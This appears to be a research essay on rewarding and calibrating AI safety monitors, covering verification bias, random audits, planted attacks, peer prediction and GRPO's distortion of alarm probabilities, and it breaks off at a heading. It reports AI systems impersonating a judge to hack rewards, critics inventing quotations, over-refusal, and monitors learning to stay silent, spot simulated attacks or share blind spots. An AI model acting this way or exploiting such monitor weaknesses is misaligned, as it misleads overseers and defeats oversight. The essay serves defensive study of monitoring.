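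On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. Critiques that listed more problems were more likely to include the real bug, but they also had more nitpicks and were more likely to include an invented bug. Monitors face the same trade-off between detection and false alarms, but here the critic sets the balance by how many claims it makes.

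McAleese and colleagues found a way to adjust the trade-off without retraining the critic. They generated 28 candidate critiques for each piece of code and chose the one with the highest score, which was its predicted rating plus a bonus for each problem it listed. A larger bonus gave more thorough critiques but also more invented bugs. The bonus works like the review charge above with the opposite sign. They didn't know which setting would be best for the people using the critiques, because testing each setting would have required a separate round of data collection and training.

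When contractors edited CriticGPT's draft critiques, the edited versions caught about as many bugs as the model alone and contained fewer false claims. The critic was also useful outside code. OpenAI ran it on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated flawless, and people reviewed the answers it flagged. In 24% of these, the reviewers agreed that the problem it found substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

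Anthropic built agents that search whole models for bad behaviour. Its breadth-first red-team agent, developed for the Claude 4 safety assessment, holds hundreds of probing conversations at once. In a test on models with planted behaviours, it found seven out of ten by producing many possibly worrying transcripts for a person to review. Rewarding an agent only for its detection rate would encourage it to hand over more transcripts.

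Another of Anthropic's agents investigates one model in depth. It found a goal that researchers had trained a model to conceal in 13% of attempts, and it tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. Running many copies and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Four independent attempts would include at least one success about 43% of the time, so pooling many copies gained less than it might have. The copies may have pursued the same wrong ideas, or the pooling step may have failed to recognise the right one. Rewarding only new findings would discourage the copies from duplicating one another, but it wouldn't help identify the correct answer.

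### Paying for an improved answer

A developer can also reward a critic for what its criticism achieves. *The Alignment Waltz* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), from Meta and Johns Hopkins University, introduces WaltzRL, a method that trains a critic alongside a model that answers users. The critic labels each answer as unsafe, needlessly unhelpful or satisfactory. If it finds a fault, it writes advice and the other model revises its answer. An answer scores 1 if a judge model finds it both safe and helpful enough, and 0 otherwise. The critic gets its main reward only if its label was correct. That reward is the revised answer's score minus the original's, so it is zero for a nitpick that leaves the score unchanged.

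| System | Unsafe answers to attacks (WildJailbreak) | Refusals of harmless requests (OR-Bench) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39.0% | 45.3% |
| Original model with a safety filter | 16.0% | 48.7% |
| Model trained without a critic | 13.2% | 11.9% |
| WaltzRL | 4.6% | 9.9% |

The filter replaces suspicious answers with refusals, so it made over-refusal slightly worse. Ordinary training produced most of the improvement in refusals, while the critic made a larger difference to unsafe answers. Training also taught the critic to intervene less often. It asked for revisions on 43% of ordinary requests before training and 7% afterwards.

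When Zhang and colleagues rewarded the critic for improvement regardless of the label, its advice still made answers better, but its labels became less accurate. A developer who wants a reliable report therefore has to reward accurate labels as well as improvement.

Their formula has a weakness that matters more when dangers are rare. The critic gets no separate reward for correct labels in its second stage of training. If it wrongly objects to a good answer and the revision is worse, the wrong label cancels the penalty, so the critic earns zero, the same as if it had not objected. After this stage, the critic intervened on 43% of the OR-Bench requests, up from 30%, although its interventions on attacks fell from 53% to 48%. In the running example, where 99.9% of transcripts are safe, a developer would want to add a penalty for unnecessary interventions.

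### Critics that have to win an argument

In debate training, a critic earns its reward by persuading a judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google Gemini model to play two roles on mathematics problems. The solver wrote a solution and the critic argued against it. A weaker model then voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was 1 minus that share.

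Debate with a critic raised the solver's peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%, and accuracy then held steady. Without the critic, the solver learned to fool the judge, for example by inserting text that impersonated the judge, and its accuracy fell as its reward rose. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the true answers.

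The critic's reports were much less trustworthy. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was right, but later it rarely did, even when its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions. This follows from the reward, which gives a critic nothing for persuading the judge that the solver is right. The critic pointed out steps that the solver had skipped, but it also quibbled over the wording of problems. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the question. Without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length. Limits of up to 150 words kept the contest balanced but left less room to explain a subtle error.

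Brown-Cohen and Kenton, two of the researchers, explain in a blog post with the same title that the critic is allowed to lie. They compare it to a lawyer who argues as strongly as possible for one side. They keep only the solver's first answer for actual use, so false criticism does no harm if it improves that answer. But people use a red-team agent's reports directly, so reviewers would have to deal with every false one. Debate is therefore better suited to training the model under test than to training an agent that reports flaws to people.

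The critic seems to have been able to recognise more errors than it learned to report honestly. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues gave it fixed solutions and rewarded it for classifying them correctly, which it learned to do. When they instead rewarded it for convincing the judge of the true verdict, it improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge was hard to persuade or inconsistent.

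## Finding out whether an alarm was right

A developer can't calculate any of these scores until someone has determined whether the transcript was dangerous or the reported flaw was real. Reviewers usually spend their time on flagged cases, so the developer learns a lot about false alarms but almost nothing about misses.

### Misses that nobody records

Medical researchers call the resulting error verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives the example of 500 patients who have a scan for cancer. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in five. Among the patients with biopsies, the scan seems to detect 91% of cancers (50 of 55). But if the same rates hold for patients without biopsies,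 about 67 patients with abnormal scans and 50 with normal scans have cancer, and the scan's real detection rate is 57%.

In machine learning the same problem is called selective labels. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes the standard case, in which a court wants to predict whether defendants will reoffend if released, but has outcomes only for those whom judges released. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) explains that an analyst could correct for the judges' choices if the data recorded everything the judges considered, but not if they relied on something unrecorded, such as a defendant's manner in court. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that the standard corrections often fail even with complete records. It proposes using experts' past decisions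 to fill in missing outcomes where the experts consistently agree. For a monitor, that would mean treating a transcript as safe because reviewers have always passed similar ones, so the monitor would repeat any mistake the reviewers share.

Verification bias does more damage in a reward than in a report, because training teaches the monitor to exploit it. Suppose the developer checks only the informative monitor's 1,089 alarms and records every other transcript as safe. The monitor then appears to have a detection rate of 100%, but its total log reward is −321 and its total Brier reward is −82.6. A monitor that reports 0% for every transcript scores zero under both rules, the best possible result, because it never triggers a check that could prove it wrong. Leaving unchecked transcripts out of the score doesn't help, because this monitor would have no scored transcripts and its total would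 still be zero.

The incentive to keep quiet is strongest on hard cases. A monitor that honestly reports an 8.3% risk loses 0.29 points on average under the log score, and one that honestly reports 50% loses 0.69. Either monitor could avoid both the check and the loss by reporting zero.

### Checking a random sample

To fix this, the developer can check some unflagged transcripts at random and give each one extra weight. If a transcript has a probability π of being checked, the developer divides the monitor's score for it by π when someone checks it and awards zero otherwise. The average reward is then π × (score/π), which is the score the monitor would have received if people had checked every transcript. Honest reporting therefore again earns the monitor the highest average reward, even though its report affects whether anyone checks the transcript. The developer has to know π for each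 transcript, and it can't be zero. This method can't use transcripts that a reviewer opened on a hunch, because nobody knows how likely the reviewer was to pick them.

OpenAI passes a random 5% of unflagged activity to the next layer of its monitoring system. In the running example, that would be 4,946 of the 98,911 unflagged transcripts, more than four times the number of alarms. People would need about 824 hours to read them at ten minutes each. The informative monitor missed ten dangerous transcripts, so the sample would contain an average of 0.5 of them, and each one found would count as 20 missed transcripts.

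| Misses found in the sample | Chance | Estimated misses | Estimated detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 32% | 20 | 82% |
| 2 | 7% | 40 | 69% |
| 3 or more | 1% | 60 or more | 60% or less |

The estimate is right on average, but no single sample can give the true answer of ten. A sample with no misses is only weak reassurance, because even if the monitor had missed 58 dangerous transcripts, there would still be a 5% chance that none of them appeared in the sample.

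Cronin and Vickers found the same instability in medicine. In their cancer example, finding one missed cancer instead of two would raise the corrected detection rate from 77% to 87%. They also simulated a study of 5,000 people in which about 10% had their diagnosis checked. The true AUROC, which measures how well a test ranks cases, was 0.75, but corrected estimates from five random selections of the same people ranged from 0.55 to 0.85. They calculate that such a study is about as precise as one in which all of 100 patients are checked.

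The developer can sample some unflagged transcripts at higher rates than others. Suppose it also has the probe from the section on likelihood ratios, which sorts transcripts into high, middle and low bands and whose errors are independent of the monitor's. Only about 203 unflagged transcripts fall in the high band, but they include 5.4 of the ten misses on average. The developer could check every unflagged transcript in the high band, 25% of those in the middle band and 2.5% of those in the low band.

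| Sampling plan | Transcripts checked | Real misses found, on average | Standard error of estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of all unflagged transcripts | 4,946 | 0.5 | 14 |
| 100%, 25% and 2.5% by band | 4,852 | 6.4 | 6 |

This is a large improvement for no extra work. The low band still needs some checks, because any case that both the probe and the monitor miss will be there. Each one found would count 40 times.

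Weighting also makes the reward erratic. Under the log score, if the informative monitor gave a dangerous transcript a 0.01% chance of being dangerous, it loses 9.2 points, or 184 after weighting. That is nearly half of its 378-point lead over the baseline of always reporting 0.1%. A developer who only wants to compare two monitors can reduce this noise by scoring both on the same checked transcripts. The baseline also loses points for the dangerous transcript, so finding it shrinks the lead by only 46 points.

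Developers can also use extrapolation for behaviours they can provoke deliberately. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* describes estimating the chance that each prompt in a set produces a harmful answer, then using the pattern among the riskiest prompts to predict the worst risk in a much larger set. When researchers extrapolated from samples as small as 900 prompts to as many as 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about dangerous information were within a factor of ten. That may be accurate enough for deciding how much checking to pay for, but it is too rough for calculating a reward.

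### When the check is wrong

Now suppose that adjudicators still recognise every dangerous transcript but wrongly judge 1% of safe ones to be dangerous. The 5% sample contains about 4,945 safe transcripts, so it would produce about 49 false misses and, on average, half a real one. After weighting, the developer would estimate about 999 misses instead of ten.

The next table shows the average effect on total rewards.

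| | Log, perfect checks | Log, 1% error | Brier, perfect checks | Brier, 1% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.1% (baseline) | −791 | −7,691 | −99.9 | −1,096.9 |
| Informative | −413 | −9,535 | −92.6 | −1,089.7 |
| Informative against baseline | +48% | −24% | +7% | +0.7% |

Under the log score, the errors make the informative monitor look worse than one that reads nothing. It gave unflagged transcripts a risk of 0.01%, so it loses 2.3 more points than the baseline on each false miss. Under the Brier score, the two monitors lose almost the same amount on each false miss, so the informative monitor keeps nearly all of its seven-point lead. This happens because the Brier score barely distinguishes between very small probabilities, which is a weakness when the labels are right.

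Training on these labels would distort both scores in the same way, because the monitor would learn to predict what adjudicators will conclude. The best probability for it to report would rise from 0.01% to 1.01% for an unflagged transcript, and from 8.3% to 9.2% for an alarm. With a review threshold of 1%, people would have to read every transcript.

The opposite mistake, overlooking dangerous transcripts, matters much less. If adjudicators overlooked a fifth of them and made no other errors, the best report for an alarm would fall from 8.3% to 6.6%.

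If the developer knows both error rates, it can correct the reward. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, construct a reward from an imperfect verdict that has the same average as a proper score based on the truth. Let *S*(*p*, 1) and *S*(*p*, 0) be the scores for reporting *p* when the transcript is dangerous and safe, *e*<sub>0</sub> the share of safe transcripts judged dangerous, and *e*<sub>1</sub> the share of dangerous ones judged safe. Then

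$$\text{reward}=\begin{cases}\dfrac{(1-e_0)\,S(p,1)-e_1\,S(p,0)}{1-e_0-e_1} & \text{if judged dangerous}\\[2ex]\dfrac{(1-e_1)\,S(p,0)-e_0\,S(p,1)}{1-e_0-e_1} & \text{if judged safe}\end{cases}$$

If the two error rates add up to 1, the formula's denominator is zero. Adjudicators then call safe transcripts dangerous as often as they do dangerous ones, so their verdicts carry no information. With the log score, the formula also needs a limit on reports, because a report of zero would otherwise earn an infinite reward whenever adjudicators judged the transcript safe.

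The correction removes the bias but not the noise. With 1% errors, a 5% sample and both monitors scored on the same checks, the informative monitor's corrected lead is 378 points under the log score, with a standard error of about 330, and 7.3 points under the Brier score, with a standard error of about 0.6. A developer who prefers the log score could raise its lower limit to 0.1%, which would make both monitors' reports on unflagged transcripts count the same. The lead would then be about 312 points, with a standard error of about 14, but the informative monitor would get no credit for identifying transcripts that are safer than average.

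It takes less work to have someone else reread the 50 or so sampled transcripts that the first adjudicator judged dangerous. If the second reader also makes errors 1% of the time, independently of the first, the false misses fall from 49 to about 0.5. Independence is doubtful when both readers are language models. Hall and Thompson report that, after investigating the Hugging Face break-in, METR warned that its AI analysts may have made errors it had not caught, and that its methods would not have held up if those analysts had been deceptive.

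Checks on alarms can also have a different error rate from checks on a random sample. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of a lung scan for blood clots. Of 131 patients with normal or near-normal scans, 57 had the standard follow-up test, and doctors judged the other 74 on different evidence. Using a better test for positive results than for negative ones makes the scan look more accurate than it is. A developer creates a similar problem by having people investigate alarms but using only another automated layer to check the random sample.

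Even when the same people review both the alarms and the random sample, they may review the random sample less accurately because so few of its transcripts are dangerous. About one alarm in 12 is dangerous, compared with one unflagged transcript in 9,900. Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that people searching images miss more targets when targets are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that rarity alone can raise the miss rate from 10% to 30–40%. In a game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If reviewers found 27% of the dangerous transcripts in the random sample, the developer would estimate that the monitor had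 missed 2.7 dangerous transcripts instead of ten.

### Planted cases

Real threats are rare in airport baggage, so X-ray machines add fictitious guns and explosives to the images of passengers' bags. A screener who spots one learns at once that it was a test, and screeners whose monthly results fall too low have to retrain. The person who planted the threat knows the right answer, so there are no errors in judging whether an alarm was right and no need to search thousands of harmless bags for a missed threat.

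Planted threats may also make screeners better at finding real ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the displays. Adding 50 displays with a T to each block of 250 helped the students find more of the original targets, with no noticeable increase in false alarms. In a later experiment, students searched for both T and O, and the benefit for each letter depended on how often the added displays contained it. Planting one kind of threat may therefore do little to help screeners find another. Ordinary feedback could make screeners worse, because nearly all of it confirms that they were right to find nothing. Caruso and colleagues describe several experiments in which accuracy feedback made people more reluctant to report a rare target.

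AI developers test monitors by planting recorded incidents and simulated attacks. If the informative monitor flags 90 out of 100 simulated attacks, the developer knows its detection rate on such attacks to within about six percentage points. A comparable estimate from random checks would require reading most of the unflagged traffic.

It is harder to tell whether that figure applies to real attacks. Suppose the monitor flags 90% of planted attacks but only 50% of real ones. A developer who confirms 90 real attacks among the alarms and assumes the 90% rate holds would infer that the monitor missed 10, when it actually missed 90. Recorded incidents are more realistic than invented ones, but they include only attacks that somebody noticed. OpenAI has reported that its monitor flagged everything its employees independently flagged, but this doesn't show that the monitor catches subtle attacks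 if employees notice only the obvious ones. Anthropic has published how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how many of those attacks the later filters pass on to a person.

A random sample can expose a large error of this kind, even though it is poor at measuring small numbers of misses. If the monitor had missed 90 real attacks, a 5% sample would contain 4.5 of them on average and would have only a 1% chance of containing none. The two methods work well together because planted cases give a precise estimate and random checks test whether that estimate is badly wrong.

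The monitor may also learn to recognise signs that an attack is simulated. If the simulated attacks share a style of file name or an unusually tidy log, training will reward the monitor for detecting those features. One safeguard is to generate harmless transcripts by the same process and penalise the monitor for flagging them. The agent under test can also spot artificial situations. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, alongside the question of whether test results carry over to real use.

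### Harms prevented and harms delayed

Acting on a correct alarm can prevent the event that would have shown it was right. If a developer stops an agent because a monitor warned of sabotage, the sabotage doesn't happen, and a careless adjudicator may record a false alarm. In the same way, detaining a defendant hides whether that person would have reoffended.

Suppose the developer stops any agent with a reported risk of at least 50% and records every stopped transcript as safe. A monitor that honestly reports 90% would then score −2.3 under the log score. If it reported about 50% instead, it would score about −0.7, whether the report was just above or just below the threshold. Training would therefore teach the monitor to understate the most serious dangers.

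The simplest solution is to score a claim that adjudicators can settle from the transcript. If someone stops the agent, adjudicators can still check whether it tried to disable logging, but they may never know whether it would have caused an outage. When the outcome matters, the developer could let a copy of the agent continue in an isolated environment with imitation tools, although a capable agent might notice the difference. For minor harms, the developer could choose not to intervene on a random 10% of alarms and count each of those outcomes ten times, but this would be unacceptable for sabotage. Waiting for real incidents would bring back the forecaster's dilemma and examine only the cases where prevention failed.

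Some harms are discovered long after the monitor's report. An agent might hide a backdoor that nobody exploits for years. If 20% of such backdoors are found within a year and the developer then records the rest as safe, a monitor whose true estimate is 10% will learn to report 2%. Counting each discovered backdoor five times would correct this, but the developer would need to know the 20% figure, and new kinds of AI system have no history from which to estimate it. A safer approach is to record the unresolved cases as unknown, have experts thoroughly examine a random sample now, and keep the transcripts. The monitor will probably be obsolete by the time the outcomes are known, but the developer can test its successors on the old cases.

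### Scoring monitors against one another

Peer prediction scores each report against other reports on the same case, so it doesn't have to wait for an outcome. The simplest version rewards a monitor when its report matches another's. This fails badly when dangers are rare. Suppose two monitors have the informative monitor's error rates and make their mistakes independently. When one sees grounds for an alarm, the other has only an 8% chance of flagging the same transcript, so the first is more likely to be rewarded if it stays silent.

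More careful versions give more points when monitors agree on an unusual report. One divides the score by how common the report is, so two matching alarms earn about 92 points and two matching reports of no alarm earn about one. Two honest monitors then average 1.07 points per transcript, slightly more than the 1.00 they would get by never raising an alarm. But if both flag exactly the transcripts that contain the word "password", they always agree and average 2.00.

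Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, prove that this problem is general. In their main example, students grade one another's essays, and can see an essay's length at a glance but must work to judge its quality. No scheme that uses only the reports, without prior knowledge of how the evidence is distributed, can guarantee that honest, careful grading earns the highest reward. In an earlier experiment, which *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes, people playing a simple peer-prediction game soon coordinated on false reports that paid more. They told the truth less often than people who had no incentive to be honest.

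A small number of trusted checks works better than peer prediction. Gao and colleagues compare combinations of the two with a simpler scheme, which scores a report against a trusted one with some probability and otherwise gives a fixed reward. The simpler scheme gives stronger incentives with fewer trusted checks, and the researchers had used it successfully for three years in a large class. *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) builds on this comparison by rating a peer-prediction scheme by how much random checking would motivate people equally well.

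Liu and Chen treat another participant's report as an imperfect verdict and apply their correction to it. They estimate the error rates from patterns of agreement across many tasks and from knowing which outcome is more common. On data from a human forecasting contest, the resulting scores came close to participants' true Brier scores. The method assumes that participants' errors are independent given the true outcome. Two copies of one monitor always agree, so they would appear to make no errors. Monitors built on different language models also share many errors, so they would cause a milder version of the same problem.

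*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) proposes peer prediction for evaluating and training language models when no stronger model is available to judge them. Its theorems show that a participant who deceives alone loses reward, but they don't cover participants who collude. Shared training can have the same effect as collusion, even without communication, because models with the same blind spot will reward one another for missing the same attacks.

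Agreement between monitors is also a poor substitute for truth when only one of them has access to the relevant evidence. A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning may be the only one to detect deliberate sandbagging, and rewarding it for matching monitors that read only the code would train it to ignore that evidence. It is better for a developer to send disputed transcripts to adjudicators at a higher rate, weighting the results to account for that rate.

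## What reinforcement learning does to an alarm score

A monitor may fail to learn to report honest probabilities even if adjudicators judge every transcript correctly and the developer chooses a proper score. A proper score guarantees only that honest reports earn the highest reward on average. The training algorithm works from a limited number of scored reports at a time, and one popular algorithm rescales the scores in a way that removes this guarantee.

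### One training step

Suppose a monitor reads a transcript of a kind that is dangerous 8% of the time. Language models choose words partly at random, so the developer can have the monitor assess the same transcript four times and get four different reports, such as 0.1%, 1%, 8% and 30%. The log score gives each report a reward once it is known whether the transcript is dangerous. The algorithm subtracts the average of the four rewards from each reward to get that report's advantage. It then adjusts the monitor's parameters to make reports with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

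| Report | Advantage if safe | Advantage if dangerous | Average at an 8% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | +0.11 | −3.10 | −0.14 |
| 1% | +0.10 | −0.79 | +0.03 |
| 8% | +0.03 | +1.28 | +0.13 |
| 30% | −0.24 | +2.61 | −0.02 |

On a single safe transcript, the algorithm reinforces a report of 0.1% the most, and on a single dangerous one, a report of 30%. It reinforces the honest report of 8% the most only when it averages over many similar transcripts, 92% of which are safe.

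### Batches with no danger in them

Training algorithms usually combine the results from a batch of transcripts before each update. If 0.1% of transcripts are dangerous, a batch of 256 has a 77% chance of containing no dangerous ones. On every transcript in such a batch, a lower report earns more reward, so about three in four updates push the monitor towards raising no alarms.

The remaining updates can make up for this because they are much stronger. If the monitor reports 0.1% for everything, one dangerous transcript pushes its reports up 999 times as hard as one safe transcript pushes them down. These pushes balance when the monitor reports the true base rate, as they do under any proper score.

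Developers often limit the size of each update to keep training stable, which can easily upset this balance. If the limit shrank the rare large updates to the size of the ordinary ones, the 77% of batches without danger would outweigh the 23% with it, and the monitor's output would drift towards zero.

The monitor also has to give a high report before the algorithm can reinforce it. Suppose training has reduced the chance of a high report on a dangerous transcript to 1%. With four reports per transcript, only about four of the 100 dangerous transcripts would get at least one high report. The other 96 would teach the monitor little about raising alarms.

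Larger batches help with the first problem because they are more likely to include a dangerous transcript, but a batch needs about 4,600 transcripts to have a 99% chance of including one. Larger batches don't help a monitor that no longer samples high reports.

### How GRPO undoes a proper score

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a popular algorithm for training language models to reason. It calculates advantages as above, then divides them by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. This keeps updates similar in size across questions, which makes training more stable.

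When the danger is rare, dividing the rewards by their standard deviation removes the large penalty for a miss. In the example, the four rewards have a standard deviation of 0.14 if the transcript is safe and 2.16 if it is dangerous, so the division reduces the weight of the dangerous outcome by a factor of 15 relative to the safe one.

| Report | Divided advantage if safe | Divided advantage if dangerous | Average at an 8% risk |
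|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | +0.77 | −1.43 | +0.60 |
| 1% | +0.71 | −0.37 | +0.63 |
| 8% | +0.20 | +0.59 | +0.23 |
| 30% | −1.69 | +1.21 | −1.46 |

Both reports that understate the risk now have a higher average advantage than the honest one. Training will make such reports more common, so the next group will report lower risks, and training will again favor understatement.

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, derive an approximation for the average advantage in a large group. If the true risk is *q*, a report of *p* has an average advantage of about

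$$q\,\frac{r_1(p)-\mu_1}{\sigma_1}+(1-q)\,\frac{r_0(p)-\mu_0}{\sigma_0}$$

Here *r*<sub>1</sub>(*p*) is the reward for reporting *p* if the transcript is dangerous, and *μ*<sub>1</sub> and *σ*<sub>1</sub> are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards in that case. The symbols with subscript 0 are the same quantities for a safe transcript.

The formula becomes very simple when the reports are close together. Let their average be *m* and their standard deviation *s*. Near *m*, the reward rises with the report at some rate *a* if the transcript is dangerous and falls at some rate *b* if it is safe. The two numerators are then *a*(*p* − *m*) and −*b*(*p* − *m*), and the two standard deviations are *as* and *bs*. The rates cancel, which leaves

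$$\text{average advantage}\approx(2q-1)\,\frac{p-m}{s}$$

When *q* is below one half, every report below the group's average has a positive advantage, however low the average already is, so the reports drift towards zero. When *q* is above one half, they drift towards 100%.

Without the division, the average advantage would be (*qa* − (1 − *q*)*b*)(*p* − *m*). Under a proper score, *qa* equals (1 − *q*)*b* when the monitor reports the true risk, so the drift stops there. Scoring rules differ only in the rates *a* and *b*, and GRPO divides these out, so replacing the Brier score with the log score would produce the same drift.

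The division also removes the effect of the reward and penalty sizes when the monitor makes a yes-or-no decision. With a reward of 99 for a correct alarm and a penalty of 1 for a false one, a monitor should flag any transcript with a risk above 1%. But when GRPO compares flags with silence on the same transcript, a correct alarm's advantage is exactly as large as a false alarm's disadvantage, so flagging becomes more likely only if the risk is above 50%. The informative monitor's alarms are right 8.3% of the time, so GRPO would train it to stop raising them.

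### Removing the division

Bereket and Leskovec tested GRPO against two algorithms that subtract a baseline from the reward but don't divide. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains a second model to predict the reward and subtracts the prediction. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) subtracts the average reward of the other reports in the group. They also tested GRPO without the division. All four used the log score.

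The first experiment used 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories, each with its own true probability of a "yes". A very simple model chose a whole percentage from 1% to 99% for each category. Under GRPO, it learned to report 1% for every category with a true probability below one half and 99% for every category above it, as the formula predicts. The other three versions learned approximately the true probabilities.

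In the second experiment, Qwen3-4B, a language model with four billion parameters, predicted the results of real biology experiments. It estimated the chance that suppressing a gene would strongly affect a given pattern of activity in cells.

| Algorithm | Calibration error, artificial | AUROC, artificial | Calibration error, biology | AUROC, biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
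| GRPO without division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.040 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 0.038 | 0.72 |

The comparison is convincing because removing a single step from GRPO removed nearly all of the error. AUROC also fell under GRPO, since a model that gives the same report for a 51% risk and a 95% risk can't rank them. But accuracy at a 50% threshold was almost identical for all four, so a developer who checked only accuracy would not notice the problem.

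Bereket and Leskovec also tested the limit that PPO and GRPO place on how much an update can change the probability of a report. Even a very strict limit caused no noticeable bias. They did not train a model on the Brier score, but they calculated the GRPO advantages for that score and found the same pattern.

Neither experiment involved rare events. The artificial probabilities were spread evenly from 0 to 1, and half of the biology examples were positive. At a base rate of 0.1%, the damage should be greater, because nearly every transcript has a risk below one half and would get the lowest possible report.

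### Forecasters trained on real events

*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) found the same overconfidence in a more realistic task. The researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket, together with news headlines from before each forecast. The reward was the Brier score.

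With ordinary GRPO, 39.3% of the forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% without the division. These percentages alone don't show which model was better calibrated, since some questions warrant an extreme forecast. But many of the ordinary GRPO forecasts were exactly zero or one, and a forecast of zero for an event that is unlikely but possible is stronger evidence of overconfidence. For example, when asked whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event, the model wrote that the chance was extremely low and then forecast zero.

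Removing the division also made some answers switch between English and Chinese or break off into gibberish. Turtel and colleagues added penalties for gibberish, for foreign-language passages and for failing to explain the forecast. These problems became less common but did not disappear.

The best model trained on 10,000 questions used ReMax, which also subtracts a baseline without dividing. Turtel and colleagues then added 100,000 automatically generated questions and combined seven forecasts from the ReMax model for each test question.

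| Forecaster, on 1,265 new questions | Brier loss | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| GRPO without division, 110,000 questions | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| ReMax, 110,000 questions, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Training on outcomes can therefore improve forecasts of uncertain events, although the market's forecasts were still much better, and it doesn't always work. In *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026) studied forecasts of which team would win an American football game, updated as the game went on. They report that rewarding forecasts with the Brier score worsens calibration in practice. They also report that it didn't work to score each play's forecast against the single result that followed.

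Developers can instead reward the model for matching a probability they have estimated in advance. Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, used this method to train a model to estimate the chance that its own answers were wrong. They sampled several answers to each question, measured how much the answers differed, and used questions with known answers to convert that measure into a probability. With GRPO, this reward produced a calibration error of 7.2% on familiar types of question and 3.2% on unfamiliar ones, compared with 15.7% and 33.3% for a Brier reward based on right and wrong answers.

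GRPO's division is a plausible contributor to the difference, though Jenane and colleagues didn't test whether it was the cause. When the target is a fixed probability, the report closest to it always has the highest reward, and dividing all the rewards in the group by the same number doesn't change that. The division does harm when the outcome varies, because GRPO then divides by different numbers for dangerous and safe transcripts.

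Their exact reward would not suit a rare danger, because it gives full reward to any report within five percentage points of the target. If the target were 0.1%, a monitor could report anything from zero to 5.1%. A developer could measure the distance from the target in log-odds instead, but would still need good probability estimates before training began.

### Adding dangerous transcripts to the training set

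The simplest remedy for empty batches is to include more dangerous transcripts than real traffic contains. Bereket and Leskovec did something similar in their biology experiment, where strong effects are naturally rare. The monitor then learns probabilities that are correct for the training mix. The table shows the probabilities an honest version of the informative monitor would learn to report.

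| Share of dangerous transcripts in training | Chance that a batch of 256 has none | Report for an alarm | Report for other transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 77% | 8.3% | 0.01% |
| 2% | 0.6% | 65% | 0.2% |
| 50% | almost zero | 98.9% | 9.2% |

The base-rate correction converts all of these reports back to 8.3% and 0.01% for deployment. A 2% share of dangerous transcripts already puts at least one in nearly every batch, so a developer worried only about batches with none has little reason to go as high as 50%.

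A higher share of dangerous transcripts also means repeating them more often. If half of every batch is dangerous and the developer has only 100 dangerous transcripts, each one appears more than once per batch on average. The monitor could then memorise them instead of learning what makes them dangerous. Turtel and colleagues showed their model each question only once, because repeated passes caused severe overfitting. But Bereket and Leskovec made 16 passes through their biology data, and the models trained without the division were still well calibrated on unseen genes.

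Enriched data can hide the damage that GRPO does. In an evenly mixed training set, any evidence of danger, however weak, raises the risk above one half. GRPO therefore teaches the monitor to report the maximum risk for every transcript with such evidence, and the monitor's detection rate may look excellent. If the maximum is 99%, an alarm with a likelihood ratio of 2 and one with a ratio of 10,000 would both get a report of 99%, which the base-rate correction would turn into 9%. Their real risks in deployment would be 0.2% and 91%, respectively.

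Under GRPO, a developer can't avoid the correction by giving the added dangerous transcripts less weight in the reward. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group, and multiplying all of those rewards by the same number multiplies the standard deviation by that number too, so the weight cancels out. For the same reason, doubling the rewards on transcripts that involve sabotage would not give those transcripts more influence on training. The developer has to apply such weights after the division or remove the division altogether.

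### When the agent learns too

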